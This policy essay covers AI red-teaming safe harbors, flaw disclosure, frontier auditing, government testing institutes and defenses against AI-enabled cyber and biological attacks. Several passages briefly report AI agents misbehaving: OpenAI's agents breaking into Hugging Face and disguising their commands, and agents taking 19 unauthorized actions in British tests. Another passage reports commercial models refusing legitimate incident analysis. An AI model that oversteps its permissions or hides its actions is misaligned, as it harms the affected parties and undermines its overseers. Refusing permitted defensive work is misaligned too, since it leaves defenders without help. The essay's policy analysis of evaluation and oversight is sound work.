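To learn whether a chatbot will help with fraud, a researcher has to ask it to. Most companies' terms of service forbid such requests and allow the company to close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that these terms also deter good-faith testing. ("Red teaming" means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.) They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney, which suspended the most. One of these researchers, the artist Reid Southen, had worked with Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem." The company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation, and replacing suspended accounts soon costs a researcher hundreds of dollars.

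Fear of a ban also affects what people study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may choose milder attacks, show their findings only to close contacts, or apply to a company's research-access program and wait for a reply that never comes. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the 23 authors and their colleagues. They concede that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, so it can't show how much research the terms prevented. Many researchers test open-weight models instead, because they can run them on their own computers without an account that a company could close.

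### What the 2024 proposal would protect

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbor, under which a company would not sue anyone who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorized under the main US anti-hacking law, and would not use copyright law against them for getting around technical locks. Such claims are a real risk. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI, the company sought dismissal by alleging that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

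A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. An AI company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith research, offer an appeal after a suspension, and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could vet applicants, so that the company couldn't admit only researchers friendly to it. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep them confidential for 90 days, and stay away from other people's data.

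Criminals could pretend to be researchers, but the legal promise would protect only people who could later show that they had followed the rules. The company would not have the final say on who had acted in good faith, whereas Meta and Anthropic had it under their 2024 policies. Checking conduct afterward works better for lawsuits than for decisions about suspending accounts, because a court can take months, while a company has to decide quickly whether a person asking about nerve agents is testing its safeguards. Vetting people in advance would help, but it would favor those who belong to an institution.

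Companies cannot promise researchers immunity from criminal law. Making an image generator produce certain illegal pictures may be a crime even when a researcher does it as a test. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted governments to add their own protections, and cited a 2022 Justice Department policy against charging people for good-faith security research.

In a newsletter post also titled *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that OpenAI had read an early draft of the proposal and extended its protection to "academic model safety research." Cohere, another developer, already allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. Other companies' safe harbors covered only traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter asking for more protection. In May 2026, Narayanan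 and Kapoor were still waiting for Congress to act.

Both of them helped write the 2024 proposal, but most of the other authors were university researchers and none were from the *AI 2027* team, so it was not a joint project of the two camps. Safety researchers did take an interest in it. Longpre presented it that October at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety organization (Longpre, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*).

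### Getting a flaw to everyone it affects

Even with a safe harbor, a researcher who finds a flaw has to know whom to tell. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop on this problem that Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held in October 2024. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini, who later brought together the people who wrote the joint statement, had made models reveal personal information from their training data. When he tested ordinary software, he had rules for whom to notify and when. With AI, he usually wrote a paper and put it online. If a developer rents out a faulty model, the fault also affects every business that has built a product on it, and Carlini didn't know which of them to warn.

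Ordinary software has an established routine for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. If many products share the flaw, a coordinator can pass the warning to their makers. At the workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a version for AI called coordinated flaw disclosure. It includes automated checks of reported flaws and a process for settling disputes. AI needs the dispute process more than most software does, because people can disagree about whether a biased or offensive answer is a flaw.

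Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model reveal private data. Under such a system, the researcher would report the prompt to the developer and a coordinator, and someone would confirm that it works. The coordinator would then warn businesses that use the model and other developers whose models might have the same weakness. The researcher would publish after the businesses and developers had had time to respond.

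The hardest step is probably working out whom to warn, because there is no common catalog of AI products and their weaknesses. Lauren McIlvenny, a security specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, added that the fault may be in the software around a model. She estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. Her estimate supports Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that ordinary engineering can prevent many AI failures.

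Skeptics and safety advocates could disagree about whether to publish flaws. A developer can fix a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but it can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If a flaw lets users get help with a biological weapon, a safety advocate may not want the details published, even after 90 days.

### What an auditor gets to see

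In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims. Unlike somebody with an ordinary account, an auditor could examine a model that a company keeps for its own researchers and check how well the company guards the model's weights. Depending on the audit, auditors might also examine a model's internal workings, training records and the minutes of decisions, and interview staff. They could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices under a nondisclosure agreement.

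The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1:** the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess a particular system
- **Level 2:** more access to confidential information and a broader look at the company's practices
- **Levels 3 and 4:** much deeper checks, which at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company

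Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Nobody can yet carry out the other two levels. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that an audit expire once the company changes something important, because findings about last month's model may not apply to today's.

Their auditors would examine misuse, unintended behavior, the theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Including social harms should appeal to skeptics who complain that SB 53 leaves out everyday harms. But the plan focuses on companies that build frontier models and keep the weights private, so its audits wouldn't cover Epic's faulty sepsis tool either.

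METR and Redwood's 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows the value of inside access. The investigators could read transcripts of what OpenAI's agents had done and discovered that some had disguised their commands, which nobody could have learned by testing ChatGPT. But the investigation came after the break-in. If OpenAI had been audited regularly, the auditors might have asked beforehand why it had left its monitoring off.

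Auditors also need to be able to publish their findings. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version. The public version would state what the auditors had not been allowed to see and why. The company could correct factual errors but not dictate the conclusions. An outsider can also check the redactions. In 2025, METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

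Britain's AI Security Institute says its counterpart, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, takes a similar position. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to explain their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor want evidence that independent researchers can use, so they would get less than they hoped for.

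Outside evaluation currently depends mostly on private contracts. These rarely become public, though OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements, and some companies don't name their evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic work regularly with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI have done so less consistently. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes how its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them.

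Europe has come closest to requiring outside evaluations. Companies that sign its code of practice must have outsiders evaluate their models if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had refused as of January 2026. California's SB 53 only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and the yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act are still a proposal.

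Yoshua Bengio and several METR employees helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Narayanan and Kapoor did not, but Rishi Bommasani, who had also worked on the safe harbor proposal, did. The camps are more directly connected through the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators founded in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. Its founding members include METR and Princeton HAL, an AI agent testing project from Kapoor and Narayanan's research group.

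### Independence when the company pays

Donors and AI companies fund most of this work. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors who compete for a company's business will approve whatever it does, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Under the Forum's first standard, payment must not depend on an audit's results. That removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an auditor may still soften a finding to get hired again.

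In other industries, auditors often try to keep any one client below 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay within 10%, a firm needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire it. Qualified people are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct stakes in a company they audit, but let other experts with stakes help if they disclosed them.

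Several proposals would change who pays auditors or who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests a federal body to accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start.

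| Remedy | How it would work | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Participating companies pay fees, and the clearinghouse assigns an auditor | Companies could decline to join |
| Common fund | Frontier companies pool their money | Auditors would still depend on the industry |
| Payment by insurers | Insurers hire auditors to estimate what they might have to pay out | Some insurers refuse to cover harm from AI |

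Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which payment model works best and didn't choose one. They want a body to oversee the auditors, like the board that Congress created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

None of these remedies would guarantee access. An evaluator funded entirely by donations would still need a company's permission to see its next model, and the company might refuse after a harsh report. Voluntary schemes also disadvantage careful companies, which pay for audits that their rivals skip. A legal duty to admit auditors would address both problems. It would also be consistent with the joint statement in Asterisk, which called for regular independent audits but didn't specify who should make companies accept them.

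### Government testers without the power to insist

Government evaluators don't need fees from AI companies, and they have had some success. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by the American and British institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed.

The American institute is now in poor shape. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its parent agency, the Commerce Department, hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting director since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking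 why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that, by November, officials had been asked to report there informally. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and attention. Either way, independent researchers would not get the evidence they want unless the center started publishing again.

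The White House's own plan for testing models is just as hard to examine. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for measuring how well models can hack. CBS News later reported that the administration had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In September, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but his administration hasn't said how it will check on them.

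The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing, partly because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But a federal clearinghouse that chose those auditors could face the same political pressure as CAISI.

Britain's AI Security Institute is much stronger. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and it publishes more than most government evaluators. It had tested over 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to test it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic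 announced the model.

The institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it has no legal power to make companies share a model, and consider its current access under threat. A company that disliked its findings could refuse to share a model next time.

Pressure to change this has grown, though the government's legislative program in May mentioned no further AI regulation, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could demand access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they cause harm (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation,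 Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of legal powers for access among the gaps in British law. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended voluntary testing but won't rule out legislation.

Public testers can also create risks. In late July 2026, the British institute ran 122 cybersecurity tests on agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. It recorded 19 unauthorized actions but found no harm outside the tests, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. A law that gave such bodies more access to dangerous models would also need to require them to contain those models properly.

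The Commons committee treats the lack of access to a model and the lack of power to stop it as separate gaps, so a legislature could require access without granting the power to stop a model. Skeptics would probably find access alone easier to accept. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention, and thought that good tests could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities. Compulsory access would restrict companies more, but they would still decide whether to release a model. Many safety advocates would want the government to be able to act on what it found.

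## Building defenses against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks

Testers may find that a model is very good at attacking software, but somebody still has to make the software safer. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about misuse depends on that work, because slow adoption of AI doesn't stop criminals. As they wrote in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attackers can do harm without first making slow changes to an organization. They think the danger depends on how well society prepares and on the offense-defense balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more.

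### How defenders coped with earlier tools

Their evidence comes from the history of computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, did billions of dollars of damage on the early internet. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The remedy was better defenses rather than restricted access to computers. Software companies built safer browsers and operating systems, tested their code automatically, got better at distributing fixes, and paid "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws.

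Some automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that no human can match, and anyone can download them for free. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks, and a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would reach each part of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders still had the advantage, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

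They admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage. The precedent also differs from the present in an important way. A fuzzer mostly shows that a program crashes, and an expert then has to work out whether anyone could exploit the crash. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model can do much of the expert's work too. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built a working attack on wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, by exploiting a flaw that the library's developers have since fixed. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks.

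### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

In April 2026, Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public but gave about 50 organizations access so they could fix important software before attackers had anything similar. The partners in this program, called Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in June. By October it had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from the program's first few months, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks this is an undercount because only some partners answered its survey.

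Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, but its staff and outside security firms had time to review only a small share of the apparent flaws. For each one, they tried to reproduce the problem and judged how serious it was. If it was real, they checked whether a fix already existed and wrote a report for the maintainers. Some maintainers asked for unreviewed findings, and Anthropic had sent more than 1,100 of these by late May. The table shows how many apparent flaws the scans had found and how many fixes were on record. The May count of fixes comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and an earlier post by the same company, which sells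 information about vulnerabilities.

| Date in 2026 | Apparent flaws | Recorded fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 97 | 0.4% |
| September 8 | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |

These percentages make the maintainers look slower than they are, because most of the findings had never reached them. By September, Anthropic had reported only about 2,300 of the flaws to maintainers, who had fixed about 9% of those. Some fixes are also missing from the record. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, noticed that Anthropic claimed 421 fixes on one web page and listed 202 on another. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for not releasing details.

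Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude estimated. Reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Claude had rated high or critical. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved the rating. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service that sends findings without human review. They confirmed six as minor flaws and hadn't yet judged the rest.

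AI has made flaws easy to find, but people still have to check and repair them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that defenders have a structural advantage therefore applies much better to Mozilla than to a project maintained by two volunteers.

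Delay also gives other people time to find the same flaws. Between September and November, duplicates in Anthropic's records rose from 2 to more than 1,600. If another researcher can find a flaw while it waits for review, a criminal probably can too.

There is little sign so far that attackers have benefited from the flaws Anthropic found. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work, and knew of attackers exploiting only two. This is reassuring, but the figures don't cover what attackers find with their own AI, which they don't disclose. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

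### Schools, hospitals and small agencies

A software fix doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it. Publishing a fix can increase the danger for a while, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then look for users who haven't updated. Narayanan and Kapoor expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They call Glasswing and a similar OpenAI grant program important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing and bug bounties to cover these organizations too.

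Anthropic has begun to offer some of this help, including models and technical support for more than half of the US states, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*. In October it started a program that sends engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems, beginning with a small group of providers. The company warned that such systems are "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix." For instance, finding more flaws does little for a small water utility that can't easily shut down its pumps to update them.

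Some of the most useful advice predates AI's ability to find thousands of flaws. Requiring a second proof of identity at login, choosing safer default settings and keeping good logs all make attacks harder to carry out or easier to detect, even before a particular flaw is fixed. But these organizations already had this advice, and many still lack the staff to follow it.

### When safeguards lock out the defender

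When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company had capable staff but had trouble getting AI to help them. It wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models, which Fortune identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out.

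Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and the attackers' data, including the stolen passwords and keys, never left the company. Platformer reported that the Trump administration had made limits on cybersecurity abilities a condition for releasing the American models. The software developer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software.

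The incident supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that restrictions can hurt defenders. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but said the incident was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Criminals can use open models too, and Platformer's writers thought an open model as capable as Mythos might plausibly help hackers more than defenders.

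Companies can also try to give defenders more access than everyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who pass its vetting. In a test of 50 tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked every task for ordinary users and 46 for users with the basic defensive level. At the next level, for people with permission to attack a system to test it, the safeguards blocked none of the tasks, and the model completed 34, as many as it did without safeguards.

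At that level, safety depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has vetted the right people. Vetting also favors organizations that apply before they need help. A large bank will probably apply early, but a school district may not learn about the program until after an attack.

### Where society can stop a biological attack

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same approach to biology. They accept that AI may make some dangerous information easier to get, but an attacker would also need materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. They recommend acting on those later steps now, in ways that would help even if the attacker never used AI:

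- screening orders for synthetic DNA
- tracking access to dangerous materials
- using AI to assess the risks of new compounds
- asking trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls

Experiments give some support to the idea that information isn't enough. In a RAND study published in January 2024, teams planned mock biological attacks, and the plans from teams with a language model were not significantly more workable than those from teams with only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with chatbots completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, though the chatbot group did somewhat better on most individual tasks.

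Today's models are much more capable than the ones in either study. Practical skill may also become less of an obstacle as machines take over laboratory work. AI can already design DNA sequences and run experiments with very little human oversight, according to a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report summarized by Legis1 (2026). A safety advocate could reasonably want DNA screening in place before researchers measure a larger effect.

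### Screening rules that nobody has finished

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Screening means checking whether a requested sequence is dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. The US government first recommended this in 2010 as a voluntary practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House decided that laboratories taking federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed its screening framework.

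In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff was still asking for the result, and wrote in a letter that it was unclear whether a new framework existed. A few weeks later, the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether the science office had finished one.

Even the 2024 framework had a large gap. Because it depended on federal funding, a customer with private money could buy from a supplier that screened nobody. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to close that gap. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, explain that it would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. According to the think tank AEI, the rule would cover every supplier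 that sells to Americans, and inspectors would audit the screening and try to get past it. In the spring, AIP's tracking page, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no progress since the bill was introduced.

The European Union is also trying to move beyond voluntary screening. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would put binding duties on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

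Compulsory screening of DNA orders is an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor's general theory. They call a government intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens companies that aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A screening law would do the first two, but they support screening anyway. They could answer that screening delays or blocks few honest customers. It also relies on a physical bottleneck, as controls on enriched uranium do, and they think AI has no equivalent bottleneck. But the DNA bottleneck will weaken if more laboratories use benchtop machines to make their own DNA, so a law that covered only mail-order suppliers could soon become outdated.

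### Safety researchers' case for adaptation

Safety researchers have made much the same case for resilience without adopting the normal technology view. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start from the falling cost of building a model. In 2020, the computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people become able to build a model with a given ability, a government trying to control that ability has to watch ever smaller companies and eventually perhaps individuals. The researchers consider this impractical and undesirable.

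They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability, taking its existence and current spread as given. Society can make a harmful use less likely, stop it from doing its initial damage, or limit what follows. The infrastructure examples in the table are theirs, and the biological ones apply their scheme to the measures in this section and to ordinary public health.

| Kind of measure | Attack on infrastructure | Biological attack |
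|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice | DNA screening and control of materials |
| Defense | AI-assisted cyber defense and shared warnings | Early detection of outbreaks and protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backup systems, rapid repair and compensation | Treatment and vaccines |

All four of Narayanan and Kapoor's biological measures aim at avoidance. Their broader program includes early warning systems, but their biological examples would do little once a disease had begun to spread. A safety advocate who expects some attack to succeed eventually would put more money into the other two rows.

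Bernardi and colleagues also expect less from adaptation than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They want it to complement limits on what companies build and release, just as countries need flood defenses even if they cut their carbon emissions. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly want adaptation to replace those limits. Bernardi and colleagues' scheme also covers risks other than misuse, such as a gradual loss of control as people hand over more decisions to AI.

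### Who pays for it

Resilience needs money from many sources, and AI companies have been among the visible donors. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organizations through Glasswing, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. It has since announced a fund with $35 million in Claude credits. That is more than three times the yearly budget of the US government's AI testing center, though the credits cost Anthropic less than their list price. Credits also pay for more scans, which open-source projects already have plenty of, while a maintainer with hundreds of unread reports has a greater need for paid colleagues.

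The American and British testing institutes mostly pay people to study models, not to repair hospital networks. Congress has funded repairs before. A 2021 infrastructure law set aside $1 billion over four years for state and local cybersecurity, or about $5 million per state per year, which each state had to share with its cities, counties and schools. In their May essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mentioned a more recent effort by members of Congress to urge the government to coordinate better on cyber risks, but noted that it was only a letter.

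Climate policy offers a rough comparison. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The equivalent share for AI would be hard to calculate, because a hospital's backup system protects it against floods and ordinary criminals as well as AI-enabled attacks. This overlap makes the spending easier to justify whichever forecast is right, but it also means that no agency has AI resilience as its main job.

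A lack of money doesn't explain the delay in DNA screening, because suppliers would do most of the checking and the White House already had a framework to revise.

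## Government power to hold back models

A government might want to keep a dangerous model off the market until defenses against it are ready. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with safety advocates more sharply about this than about anything else. They argued for their position most fully in a May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts half of it.

### A normal economy with abnormal dangers

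Thompson called the normal technology essay one of the best and wisest pieces he had seen about AI. He thinks its account of the economy fits the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, US economic growth was average and unemployment was still under 5%. Employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, who had recently seemed vulnerable to automation.

He doesn't think AI's dangers are normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he points to risks in hacking and biology and fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many other fields. Models also gain abilities that their developers didn't expect, which he thinks sets AI apart from earlier technologies. He concludes that the government has to stop companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous.

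Narayanan and Kapoor already rely on defenses, rather than slow adoption, to protect people from criminals, so they mainly object to Thompson's remedy. Because he didn't specify which restrictions he wanted, they worked out what it would take to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Their reply is more useful as a case against nonproliferation than as a rebuttal of Thompson, who may want milder restrictions.

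### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson had written of "extraordinary regulations". Narayanan and Kapoor treat "extraordinary" as a matter of degree and give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It restricts people because of harm that somebody anticipates, before anyone has demonstrated it. This counts for more if a less restrictive measure could also deal with the risk.
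- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

None of these marks rules a measure out, but the more of them a measure has, the better its justification must be.

The test suits misuse better than misalignment. If a fraudster uses a chatbot to rob someone, the fraudster is directly responsible, and restricting the chatbot's maker burdens a third party. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after the reply came out, there was no criminal to blame. An order restricting OpenAI's tests after the breach would have burdened the company that caused the harm, in response to harm that had already happened. The order might still have bypassed normal lawmaking, but it would have been much less extraordinary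 than most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

### Why they expect nonproliferation to fail

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons, the usual example of how to control a dangerous technology. Governments have spent decades on treaties, inspections and diplomacy to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and have sometimes used military force. These efforts have partly worked, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are well known and a rival state can match the best models within months.

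The skeptics think a government serious about containing a dangerous AI capability would have to keep adding restrictions, first on open-weight models, then on access to the models that companies run on their own servers, and eventually on the release of each new model. The next technology with dangerous uses would prompt the same demands. The skeptics ask people who want restrictions to say where they would stop.

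The United States has had similar arguments before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the public has sometimes accepted new government powers, as when dynamite bombings led to more FBI surveillance.

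The "AI as normal technology" skeptics also consider nonproliferation brittle, because if society relies on it alone and neglects other defenses, one discovery that makes models much cheaper to train could do great damage. They had already warned in 2025 that restrictions would concentrate power and leave many products with the same weaknesses.

In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Leicht doubts that AI is as hard to contain as encryption software was. Encryption software escaped control because anybody could copy it, whereas AI companies need huge data centers, scarce chips, heavy investment and the government's goodwill. A government could also use the most advanced AI to track chips and watch for rival developers. Leicht dislikes the prospect of such control but thinks it could last.

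Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different stages. Chips are a bottleneck for training a leading model, but once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them. To stop the copying, a government would need the kind of surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, so Leicht's argument that control is feasible does little to address their objection about freedom.

Narayanan and Kapoor make some concessions. They call US export controls on AI chips a "modest intervention", since countries routinely restrict sensitive goods to protect a technological lead. But they doubt the controls do much to keep dangerous abilities from the public. They put voluntary testing before release low on their scale, and accept that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. They disagree with safety advocates mostly about whether delay should be a main defense.

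### The June executive order

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about voluntary testing when the White House plan for it was still a rumor. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose. Under the order, this part cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

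According to Tom's Hardware, an earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days instead of 30. The public could still wait longer than 30 days, because that period comes before the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have exclusive access.

The order includes a resilience program that directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, and to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. But it provides no new money, and only directs the budget office to find out whether existing grant programs have money available.

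The arrangement is voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse. Leicht writes that the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organizations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and told OpenAI to delay releasing its GPT-5.6 models. He expects that officials who see every model first will learn to delay one without banning it, by dragging out the tests or returning calls late. That would be hard for outsiders to detect, particularly when the test is classified.

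### Eighteen days without Fable

The government took much stronger action on June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. The Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

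The letter didn't explain the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government didn't publish its own account.

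Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department has done this fairly often for sales of chips to China, but never as broadly as in this directive. It withdrew the directive on June 30 in a letter from Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

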